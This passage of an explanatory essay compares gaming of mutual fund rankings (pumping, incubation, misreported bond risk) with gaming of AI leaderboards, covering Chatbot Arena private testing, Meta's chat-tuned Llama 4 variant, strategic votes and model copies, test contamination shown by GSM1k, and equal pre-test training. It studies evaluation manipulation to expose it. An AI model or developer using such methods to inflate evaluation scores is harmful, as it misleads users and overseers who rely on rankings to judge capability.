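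Later evidence suggests that pumping was less specific to top funds. *Portfolio pumping* (2009) used fund managers' daily trades, which is closer to direct observation, and found more pumping among poor performers. Duong and Meschke's *The Rise and Fall of Portfolio Pumping Among U.S. Mutual Funds* found it particularly pronounced among both the best and the worst funds. Picking top funds would have exposed an investor to more pumping than picking mid-ranked ones, but avoiding top funds would not have reliably prevented that exposure.

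Duong and Meschke also found that pumping increased between 1997 and 2001 and then fell sharply. By then, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had begun to investigate. Investment Executive's *Regulators probe portfolio pumping at funds* describes an SEC task force that found 30 to 40 funds with gains of three to five percentage points on the last day of a quarter, many times the average effect. The SEC later censured two firms, ABN Amro and Oechsle, in what it called its first major enforcement action on the practice, according to Financial Planning's *SEC Censures Two Advisors For Portfolio Pumping*.

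Duong and Meschke think the decline most likely came from academic and press attention, which led to pressure from investors and to SEC enforcement. That seems reasonable, though these pressures came so close together that we can't tell from the timing how much of the decline enforcement caused by itself. Some of the trading also seems to have moved to funds with less to gain from it. Wang (2024), in *Portfolio pumping in mutual fund families*, found that managers of less successful funds bought stocks held by star funds at the same company. This inflated the star funds' results at quarter-ends after 2002, when the SEC had tightened its rules, and the stocks' prices then reversed.

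### Opening only the winners

A company can also improve a fund's record before outsiders can buy it. In *incubation*, the company starts several funds privately, waits, and then opens some of them to the public. Suppose it starts ten funds whose returns differ only by luck, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After a one-year trial, the best of the ten will be 7.7 points above the mean on average. Its record is genuine, but buyers never see the other nine. A developer that tests private variants of an AI model and publishes only the best one can raise its published score in much the same way.

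Evans (2010) found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* that funds in incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk. When they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other funds, but the outperformance disappeared. *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, published by Darden, the business school where Evans works, describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. The firm publicised that fund heavily and investors put in more than $2 billion, but the fund's later performance was mediocre.

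Fund companies seem to have chosen which incubated funds to open to the public by total return, the number that buyers look at. An earlier paper, *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009), found that incubated funds with higher total returns were more likely to open, while risk-adjusted returns made no difference. A fund could therefore improve its chances of opening by taking more risk in a good market.

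But fund companies do not always use incubation to find a flattering record. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, confirmed the average advantage, at up to 3.41% a year, but found that many of the released funds had underperformed in private. These underperformers tended to have lower relative risk and objectives that attract large inflows, so the companies could expect to collect fees from them anyway.

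Incubation clearly inflated the average record of newly opened funds. An advantage of that size should push many of them up any ranking that counts their private years, so incubated funds are probably overrepresented among highly ranked young funds. We can't tell from the average how many reached the very top. Researchers who leave the private years in their data will also overestimate skill. Evans found that screening funds by age fixes this, but screening out small funds does not.

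### Bond funds in the wrong company

Riskier bonds usually pay more, so a fair ranking compares a bond fund with others that take similar risks. If a fund appears safer than it is, its extra income looks like skill.

*Don't Take Their Word For It* (Chen, Cohen and Gurun, 2021) compares the credit quality that American bond funds reported to Morningstar with the bonds they held. It concludes that up to 31.4% of funds reported safer portfolios than they held. These funds beat their supposed peers on average, received more of Morningstar's stars and attracted more money, but their performance was mediocre compared with funds of similar true risk. They also did markedly worse when the prices of junk bonds, those with low credit ratings, collapsed.

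Morningstar rejected the conclusion when an early version of the paper appeared in 2019. It argued that the mismatch came largely from how the researchers treated unrated bonds in Morningstar's holdings data. An unrated bond may be safe, and a fund can have honest grounds for reporting it as safe. The *Journal of Finance* published the paper two years later with its main finding intact.

The losses in junk-bond crashes are good evidence that these funds carried more risk than their peers, because returns don't depend on how a database labels a bond, but they don't show that anyone misreported. The funds also had higher ratings than the rest of their category, which is direct evidence of enrichment if the classification holds up. This extra risk is more worrying than pumping because the advantage it gives can last for years and then reverse in a single crash.

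### Why fees cannot screen out imitators

Changing how managers are paid may not solve this problem. Foster and Young (2010) proved in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* that, under strong but not absurd assumptions, no contract based only on past returns can attract skilled managers without also attracting unskilled ones.

Their argument starts with an unskilled imitator. He keeps investors' money in safe assets and uses it to back bets against a rare event, much as an insurer sells cover against earthquakes. Each year without the event, he collects the premiums, which look like a steady profit. If the event happens, he loses the whole fund. When the bets are fairly priced, he can beat the safe return by 10% in a given year with a probability of 1/1.1, or about 91%, and do so five years in a row with a probability of 1/1.1⁵, or 62%. In general, if a skilled manager multiplies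 money by M relative to the safe return, the imitator can match that result with a probability of 1/M.

Suppose that of 100 managers, 10 can reliably beat the safe return by 10%, 10 are imitators, and 80 honestly earn the safe return. After five years, the top of the ranking contains the 10 skilled managers and about 6 imitators. Imitators then make up about 38% of the leaders, compared with 10% of the whole field, and investors can't distinguish them from the skilled managers by their returns.

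Performance fees alone will attract the imitators. Suppose a skilled manager would receive $2 million for a year's work on a $100 million fund. An imitator with no skill collects the same fee 91% of the time, so he expects about $1.8 million. To deter him, the contract must include a $20 million penalty if the fund collapses, because he would face it only 9% of the time. He may not have $20 million by then, so every manager must deposit it in a safe account beforehand.

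That deposit also drives away the skilled manager. She could have invested her own $20 million at 10% above the safe return and earned an extra $2 million, which equals the fee. Raising the fee to $3 million doesn't help, because the deposit then has to rise to $30 million and she gives up $3 million. Any penalty large enough to keep out the imitator also leaves her no reason to sign.

The proof requires that investors see returns but not the positions behind them, that imitators can place these bets at fair prices, and that managers care only about the money they expect to make. It also requires that deposits earn no more than the safe return, and that skilled managers could invest their own money as well as they invest other people's. Some of these conditions will often fail. A manager who fears disgrace or prison faces a penalty even without a deposit, and one who has little money of her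 own gives up less than in the example. The theorem does not establish how many real managers behave like the imitator.

Foster and Young show that postponing bonuses, or clawing them back after losses, does not solve the problem either. They propose letting investors see the manager's positions and strategy, which would reveal the imitator's bets in the first year, while his returns still looked excellent.

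## Chatbot Arena and private testing

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chatbots by popular vote. It began in 2023 as an academic project, later became LMArena, and is now called Arena. AI developers have tested many versions of a model on it anonymously and then released one, much as fund companies try out several funds in private and choose which to open.

A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players in sports and games. If models i and j have ratings Rᵢ and Rⱼ, then

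P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a battle, and a 100-point lead gives the stronger model a 64% chance. The site chooses the ratings that make the actual votes most likely. This lets it compare models that have never been paired. If A beats B in 60% of their battles and B beats C in 60% of theirs, the odds multiply (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1), so A should beat C about 69% of the time.

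The top models have similar ratings. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) noted in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-ranked model beat the 20th in only 58% of battles. Under the rating formula, that is a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so a small rating error can move a model several places.

### Testing in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Chatbot Arena, and the team began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear in unusually few battles.

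"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 anonymous models that Meta was testing shortly before releasing Llama 4, based on battles collected in early 2025. The count was 43 including the site's separate board for questions about images. Google had 10 on the main board, and academic labs had none. The site published scores only for models that developers released, so the public didn't see how the other versions had done.

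The winner's curse inflates the best of several scores even if all the versions are equally good. On average, the top score exceeds the true rating by 0.56 standard errors with two versions, about 2 with 27, and about 2.2 with 50.

The size of this advantage in points depends on the number of votes. After n votes against well-matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of roughly 347/√n points, ignoring ties and uncertainty in the opponents' ratings. After 3,000 votes this is 6.3 points, so the highest-rated of 27 would be overrated by about 13 points, or about four places at 3 points per place.

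Singh and colleagues also submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the real site twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would still have gained four places.

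They then submitted two versions of a larger model. Both were candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring one.

The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but it reports them inconsistently. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. Even a 50-point gain would require the versions' scores to vary with a standard deviation of about 27 points, and chance accounts for only 6 points after 3,000 votes. Most of that gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the versions.

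### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects to the simulation because the researchers drew scores from bell curves whose spread they had chosen, so the size of the gain reflected their choice and nothing about the site. LMArena puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The rough formula above gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's estimate is reasonable if luck is the only difference between versions.

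In its reply, LMArena also defends private testing itself. It argues that a good benchmark should help developers find and release their best model, because users then get a better one. It also says that any score boost that is more than trivial has to come from substantial improvements to the model.

LMArena correctly points out that the identical models' scores have overlapping margins of error, so they are no evidence of a real difference. But this doesn't answer the complaint that developers could select models based on score differences that weren't real.

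LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many versions as it has capacity for. By its count, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Still, LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer may test several versions, which suggests the old policy had not made this clear.

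It also promised to mark the models it had retired and, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, to label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every private score and a limit of perhaps three versions at a time.

New votes gradually remove the effect of luck on a rating. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions with 2,000 votes each and picks the highest-rated one, its rating will be about 16 points too high. If the test votes stay in the count, 2,000 new votes reduce the error to about 8 points, and 18,000 reduce it to about 1.6. Hays and colleagues note that the site could remove the error at once by leaving the test votes out of the ranking.

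New votes can't remove a real preference among voters. In the score formula S = T + G + e, they reduce the noise e but leave skill T and gaming G in place. The next table again shows the best of 27 versions after 3,000 votes each. In two of the cases, the versions truly differ, with a standard deviation of 15 points, a figure I chose for illustration.

| How the 27 versions differ | Winner's lead over the average version | Lead left after unlimited new votes |
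|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 13 | 0 |
| In skill | 33 | 28 |
| In charm unrelated to usefulness | 33 | 28 |

LMArena is right about the first two rows, because the boost disappears in the first and users get a better model in the second. But the votes look the same in the second and third rows, so a lead that survives new votes may still have nothing to do with skill. LMArena's claim that a lasting boost must reflect a better model holds only if voters reward nothing but skill.

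### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a model named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta offered a different version of Maverick for download.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that when LMArena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

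Meta labelled the model experimental and "optimized for conversationality", and the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta did not say that the score did not apply to the version it released. When The Verge asked about this, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and had tuned this one for chat.

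LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made clearer that it had submitted "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its rules.

Luck is unlikely to explain a drop from second place to below several older models. Voters preferred the experimental version's answers, so new votes would probably have kept it near the top. Whether its style was gaming depends on what the vote is meant to measure. People who want lively conversation may have found that version better, but those who chose Maverick for its rank, to summarise contracts or write code, had no reason to expect that emoticons had helped to earn that rank, and they couldn't download that version anyway.

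The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a developer that tested 27 private versions before one model appeared in second place. This is the best-documented case of private testing followed by a top rank that the released product didn't match. But Singh and colleagues never saw the private scores, so we don't know how much of the rank came from choosing among the 27 and how much from deliberately tuning for voters. One case also can't establish that gaming is more common at the top of the board than lower down. Developers that test the most versions also tend to have the most money and the strongest models, so their high ranks are weak evidence of gaming.

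### Uneven data and missing models

Developers can also fit a model to voters' tastes by training it on the questions that voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data through the battles it took part in, and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% was spread over 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and 8.9% over 41 fully open-source ones. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for one from the startup Reka.

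LMArena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models because it left out downloadable ones such as Llama, and gave 40.9% instead. The two open categories in the paper add up to 38.6%, so the dispute is mainly about what counts as open. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that large labs happen to have several of them.

Old questions are useful to developers because visitors ask some of them again. Of the questions Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test how much such data helps, they trained three copies of a model with 7 billion weights, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

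| Arena examples in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena. LMArena replies that the experiment involved no human votes and is therefore weak evidence about the live site. The experiment also can't distinguish gaming from skill, because answering people's questions well is a real ability that a multiple-choice exam may not measure. Separating the two would require checking whether the third copy's answers were more correct or only more appealing.

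Separately, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had all but disappeared from battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Among downloadable models, 88% had nearly disappeared, as had 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones.

Removing old models can bias the ratings when the mix of questions changes, because the Bradley–Terry model can compare models through shared opponents only if the battles remain comparable. The mix has changed. Russian questions, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that is good at Russian but was removed early still has a rating based mostly on English questions.

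Singh and colleagues simulated a ranking of four models on two kinds of task. Removing one model halfway through, just as the mix of tasks changed, reordered the other three. They chose the models' strengths to show that this could happen, so the simulation doesn't measure how wrong the real rankings were.

### Manipulation from outside

Private testing depended on the site's permission, but there are other ways to exploit the voting system. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied casting strategic votes, asking questions chosen to suit one model, and adding copies of other models to make a favoured one look better. They took a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes and added up to 10,000 strategic votes or battles on chosen questions, or up to 10 copies of another model with all its battles. Each method could lift some models by 15 to 20 places, and a combination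 of methods lifted one model by 45.

*Leaderboard Hacking* did not test vote manipulation on the live site, whose main board has more than 5 million votes. The number of manipulated votes needed is roughly proportional to the total, so the same shift there would take about 50 times as many. The smaller boards for subjects such as code have about as many votes as the test data, so they are easier targets. The paper demonstrates a weakness but does not show that anyone has used it to reach the top.

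Hays and colleagues studied developers who openly submit copies of their own model. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one enters five copies, it holds 5 of the 14 entries and its chance rises to 36%. In simulations based on Arena ratings from January 2026, a single copy lifted some models by seven places or more. The advantage was larger on leaderboards with few votes and would vanish with unlimited votes.

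One proposed remedy is for each developer to rank its own models in advance. No model could then score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. The developer would have to rank one copy first before seeing the votes, so a lucky score for another copy would no longer help.

### How large must a lead be?

Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried before publishing a score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculated how many hidden versions it would take before a lead might be due to luck.

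If the developer tried only one version, a lead of 1.64 standard errors over a fixed rival passes the usual 5% test. If it picked the best of 27 versions, the lead must reach 2.90 standard errors, because the simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides the 5% by 27.

That correction can be too strict. Versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions, so the best of 27 versions is less likely to get a large lead by luck than the best of 27 unrelated models. Yang and Chen split the luck in each version's lead into a part that all the versions share and a part specific to that version. For a fixed value of the shared part, the probability that all 27 stay below a given lead is the probability for one version raised to the 27th power. They then average this result over the possible values of the shared part. In their scenarios, 27 related versions required the same threshold as 5 to 19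 independent ones.

They applied this to Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks downloadable models by their average score on fixed sets of questions. In the leaderboard's first edition, they compared 394 pairs of models with adjacent ranks and different developers. The higher-ranked model's median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and only three leads were significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for hidden versions.

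The next table shows those three claims and two high-ranked ones from the second edition. Each claim is that a model beats a neighbour from another developer. The last column assumes that the scores of any two hidden versions have a correlation of at least 0.56.

| Claim | Lead in standard errors | One version | Best of 27, Bonferroni | Best of 27, related versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First edition, 1st place | 2.61 | passes | fails | fails |
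| First edition, 2nd place | 3.26 | passes | passes | method does not apply |
| First edition, 3rd place | 1.81 | passes | fails | fails |
| Second edition, 1st place | 2.44 | passes | fails | fails |
| Second edition, 4th place | 3.01 | passes | passes | passes |

The first edition's top claim could still hold with 27 hidden versions if those versions were similar enough. Their correlation would need to be at least 0.69, or 0.85 after Yang and Chen allow for the uncertainty in their other estimates. Nobody outside the company can check the correlation, and even a developer could easily measure the wrong one. In a family of five versions that Yang and Chen trained themselves, the typical correlation across all questions was 0.90. For an equal average of the two tests they used, it was only 0.46, because the smaller test produced 91% of the noise in that average. When they treated whole subjects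 in the larger test, instead of single questions, as randomly sampled, it rose to 0.92.

A model can fail this test and still be better than its neighbour, and failing does not mean that anyone hid anything. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's testing on Chatbot Arena, and Yang and Chen don't know how many versions the developers on the Hugging Face board tried. The method also covers only candidates that a developer fixed in advance, not models that a developer keeps adjusting in response to their scores.

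On this leaderboard, ordinary noise was a bigger problem than hidden selection. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) makes the same point about first place. In data modelled on the second edition, the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time when the questions varied by chance. Someone who always takes the top model from such a table is often choosing almost at random among the leaders, which selects for gaming only if gaming helped put them there.

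### Why developers chase rank

The fund studies measured how much money a higher rank brings in, but the evidence for AI models is much thinner. Hays and colleagues cite examples of consumers, investors and technology companies that treat Arena ranks as a signal of quality. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) says that rank correlates with commercial adoption, citing earlier work. Neither paper measures how many customers a model gains when it moves up a place. A correlation would be expected even if rank had no effect on adoption, because good models should attract both votes and customers.

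Developers act as if rank matters. A Google model took first place on Chatbot Arena on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took first place the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that a company could hardly reach first place twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once.

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this competition as a game. Each developer has a model of fixed ability and can pay for extra training aimed at the benchmark. The developer's payoff is the reward for its final rank minus the cost of that training. The paper examines whether the game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

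Suppose model A would score 80 without training for the test and model B would score 79. First place is worth $10 million, second place is worth $4 million, and each extra point costs $1 million. If neither developer trains for the test, B's developer can spend slightly more than $1 million to overtake A and gain $6 million. A's developer then spends a little to retake the lead, and B's developer responds. Once A reaches 85, overtaking it would cost B's developer more than the $6 million gain, so B's developer is better off spending nothing. But if B's developer spends nothing, A would win without training for the test, so A's developer is wasting its money and stops. B's developer then has a reason to start again.

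Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever overtaking some neighbour costs less than the extra reward for doing so. There is then no equilibrium in which each developer settles on a definite amount of training. They also prove that if such an equilibrium exists, the models rank in order of true ability and nobody trains for the test. The danger in this game is therefore more that the ranking never settles than that it settles in the wrong order. While it keeps changing, a weaker model can be on top because its developer trained last.

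The result depends on how much effort it takes for one model to overtake another, and in Chen and colleagues' example it took very little. They trained five sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on a test of common-sense language understanding and fitted curves to the scores. By those curves, 18 training steps of eight examples each would have been enough to change the models' order. They suggest making overtaking harder by giving every model the same training before the test.

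The game simplifies by assuming that developers know one another's abilities exactly, that luck doesn't affect scores, and that stronger models use extra training at least as well as weaker ones. It doesn't imply that the leaders have gamed more than everyone else, because all the developers near the top may train equally hard for the test.

Gordienko and colleagues asked how much of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to reach first place. Many benchmarks average the scores from separate tasks. Suppose there are 20 tasks, the leader averages 73%, and another model scores 70% on every task, which puts it 60 points behind in total. If training on a task's questions raises the model's score on that task to 100%, it gains 30 points, so training on two tasks is enough to tie for first place.

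They did this calculation for real leaderboards, again assuming that training on a task brings a perfect score on it and leaves other scores unchanged. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models, the median model would need to train on 13 tasks to reach the top by average score. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, it would need 16. Only about 1% of the models on BIG-Bench Hard, and 14% of those on MMLU, could reach the top with five tasks or fewer. Leaked answers to a few tasks can therefore determine the order among the leading models, but they rarely put an ordinary model first. Real leaks usually bring less than a perfect score, so a developer would often need more tasks than this.

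The number of tasks needed also depends on the scoring rule. If the leaderboard instead averages the share of rivals that a model matches or beats on each task, the median model needs 22 of the 24 tasks on BIG-Bench Hard and about 45 of the 57 subjects on MMLU. A perfect score on one task then counts for no more than narrowly beating every rival on it. But a model's score also depends on which other models are on the board. Partly for that reason, the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a widely used benchmark suite, adopted plain averages in 2025, although they are easier to rig.

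## Do rankings hold on fresh tests?

If the leading models ranked high because they gamed one test, the order of the models should change on a new test of the same kind. Researchers first checked this with image classifiers, programs that label photographs, long before chatbots had leaderboards.

### ImageNet and Kaggle

ImageNet is a public collection of labelled photographs. For most of a decade, researchers competed to write programs that labelled its test images most accurately, and they tuned those programs against the same images, so some of the progress could have come from fitting those particular images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They took new photos from Flickr, the site ImageNet's makers had used, uploaded over a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original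 instructions. They also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images.

Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

| Test and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
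| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |

ImageNet's former leader fell to third, but its new score matched the new leader's to a tenth of a point.

Three things could have lowered the scores: an unlucky draw of new images, tuning to the old ones, or new images that were harder. With 10,000 new photos, luck accounts for about a point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. The later models came after more rounds of tuning on the same test, so they should have dropped furthest if tuning was to blame. Instead they tended to drop less. On ImageNet the results lie close to a line,

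new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so models that had scored 60% and 80% would now score about 46% and 69%, and the gap between them would grow from 20 points to 22. The team could also restore almost all of the original accuracy by choosing only the easiest of the candidate photos, which suggests that difficulty caused the drop.

But a harder test can by itself spread models further apart, which could hide some tuning. If harder photos alone would have widened the gap to 25 points, tuning could have accounted for three points of the old lead without anyone noticing. Any such effect was too small to disturb the order much. The retest also can't detect shortcuts that work on both sets of images. A program that recognised boats by the water around them would have kept its rank, because new photos from the same site show boats on water too.

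Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, offers a cleaner comparison. It randomly splits each contest's test into a public and a private part, so neither should be harder than the other. Contestants submit answers for both parts but see only their public scores until the contest ends, when the private scores decide the winner.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 entries each. In most of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average difference was within two points of zero. Five had larger gaps, but all five had very small test sets or a split that was not properly random.

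The researchers also looked separately at the top tenth of entries by public score, where any selection for tuning to the public test should be clearest. In two of the four largest accuracy contests, these entries' public and private scores agreed closely. In the third, their public scores were about a point higher than their private ones, and in the fourth, about a point lower. A finer statistical test found that gaps too large to be chance were most common among the top tenth and least common among teams' first entries. This weakly suggests that the top tenth contained more tuned entries, but the test counted gaps in both directions and treated similar entries as independent.

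Roelofs and colleagues did not study changes in rank, because luck alone can reorder entries with nearly equal scores. They showed that leaders' public scores were close to their private ones, but not how often the public leader went on to win. They also could not have detected a flaw that affected both the public and private parts of a test. For example, if most of the scans from sick patients came from one hospital's machine, a program that recognised the machine would score equally well on both parts.

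### New school mathematics problems

Kaggle hides the test answers from contestants. Language model developers have less control over what their models see, because the training text comes from much of the web and may include a test and its answers. A new, private test written to match the public one can reveal whether this has happened.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made such a copy of GSM8k, a set of 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their version, GSM1k, has 1,205 new problems, all written by people without help from a language model. One problem is to find the price at which a man must sell six shares, bought at $40 each, to make $24.

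The new problems were carefully matched to GSM8k's in difficulty. Nineteen people who tried to pick the one new problem from a group of five were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Another 14 people had 15 minutes for each set and solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. Two language models trained before GSM8k existed also did about equally well on both. So if a newer model does much worse on the new problems, it is unlikely to be because they are harder.

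The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old test. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral family did worse on the new problems at nearly every size, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models barely dropped. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of the old test tended to drop further (rank correlation of about 0.6), so memorization probably explains part of the loss. But even the models that dropped most could solve new problems, and Phi-2 still got more than half of them right after losing 6 points.

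Zhang and colleagues also tested some lesser-known models from near the top of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems. This is the most direct evidence in these retests that a high rank can select for gaming. But they compared those models with others that had similar scores, not with lesser-known models further down the leaderboard, so we can't tell how much more gaming there was at the top.

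The researchers think the strongest models showed no sign of a drop probably because such models learn to solve these problems whether or not they have also seen the answers. Their developers may instead have removed test questions from the training data more carefully. But Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model, was the only one in its family that showed no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

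That is plausible, because leaked answers help only with problems a model would otherwise get wrong. A model that can solve 95% of a test unaided gains at most 5 points from knowing every answer, while one that can solve 60% could gain 40. On an easy test, the best models have the least to gain from gaming. This is the favourable case in the score formula, where skill and gaming are negatively correlated. The argument applies much less to a test that even the best models mostly fail.

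GSM1k can't detect whether a developer trained a model on thousands of similar problems, because that training would help on both the original test and the fresh one. It also covers only school arithmetic.

Newer retests also cover models other than chatbots. *SHELF* (2026) ranks embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search program can find similar passages. It tests them on artificial library records that no developer could have trained on. In an early comparison, its rankings correlated at 0.88 and 0.78 with those from two collections of real books and catalogue entries. After the researchers added more models, the rankings from two real collections correlated at 0.96. The new test therefore recovered most of the order, though its rankings matched those from existing tests somewhat less closely than two existing tests matched each other.

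### Giving every model the same preparation

Drilling a model on questions like those in the test is harder to classify than memorising answers, because it can teach either a useful skill or little beyond the format of one exam. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard for downloadable models, lets every model train on such questions before the test, to avoid ranking a weak model that has practised above a strong one that hasn't.

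Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Before each test, they trained every model on practice questions from that benchmark, using three different settings and keeping the version that did best on a separate set of questions. They then compared the resulting rankings with those of the models as released.

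They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means the rankings agree on 76% of pairs, and a τ of 0.76 means they agree on 88%.

| Measure | Models as released | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
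| τ between the two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average τ between Natural Questions and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Average τ between benchmarks and prediction of new text | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Equal preparation made rankings more similar for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It also cut the share of model pairs for which two benchmarks disagreed about which model was better, from about 24% to 12%. Much of the apparent variety in the models' strengths seems to have come from differences in preparation.

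The last row of the table compares the benchmark rankings with how well each model predicted articles, forum posts and papers written in 2025. The text was written after all the models were released, so none could have memorised it. Among base models, which have no extra training to follow instructions, the ranking on this test before any preparation had a τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after preparation. Preparation therefore seems to have uncovered a difference that already existed between the models. For models with instruction training, τ was only 0.51. The researchers attribute the lower figure to that training, because it tends to improve benchmark scores and worsen the prediction of ordinary text.

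Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a way to prepare models when no practice questions exist. They first train the model on one question with a known answer. Then the model answers each test question many times without seeing the official answers, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. To check whether the model was adapting to those particular questions, they also trained models on half of a maths test and scored them on the other half. The two scores were nearly the same.

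They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several models that other researchers had built by training it further in mathematical reasoning. According to the published scores, the extra training had added an average of 27 points. Once every model had the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, though one model trained on answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead.

The 27-point lead isn't necessarily all gaming, because people who use the models as released do get better answers from the specially trained ones. It misleads only if taken as evidence that the makers of those models had found a way to improve reasoning beyond what a little practice on the task would bring. Equal preparation doesn't remove memorised answers, so a base model that had seen the test could catch up partly by remembering it.

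The method also has practical limits. Many developers don't let outsiders retrain their best models, and many benchmarks have no practice questions. The 61 models in the larger study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion weights, so they varied widely in size but included none of the largest. Equal preparation would also improve the incentives, according to Chen and colleagues' model of leaderboard competition. They proved that, under mild conditions, it gives the competition a single stable outcome in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality.

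### One factor behind many tests

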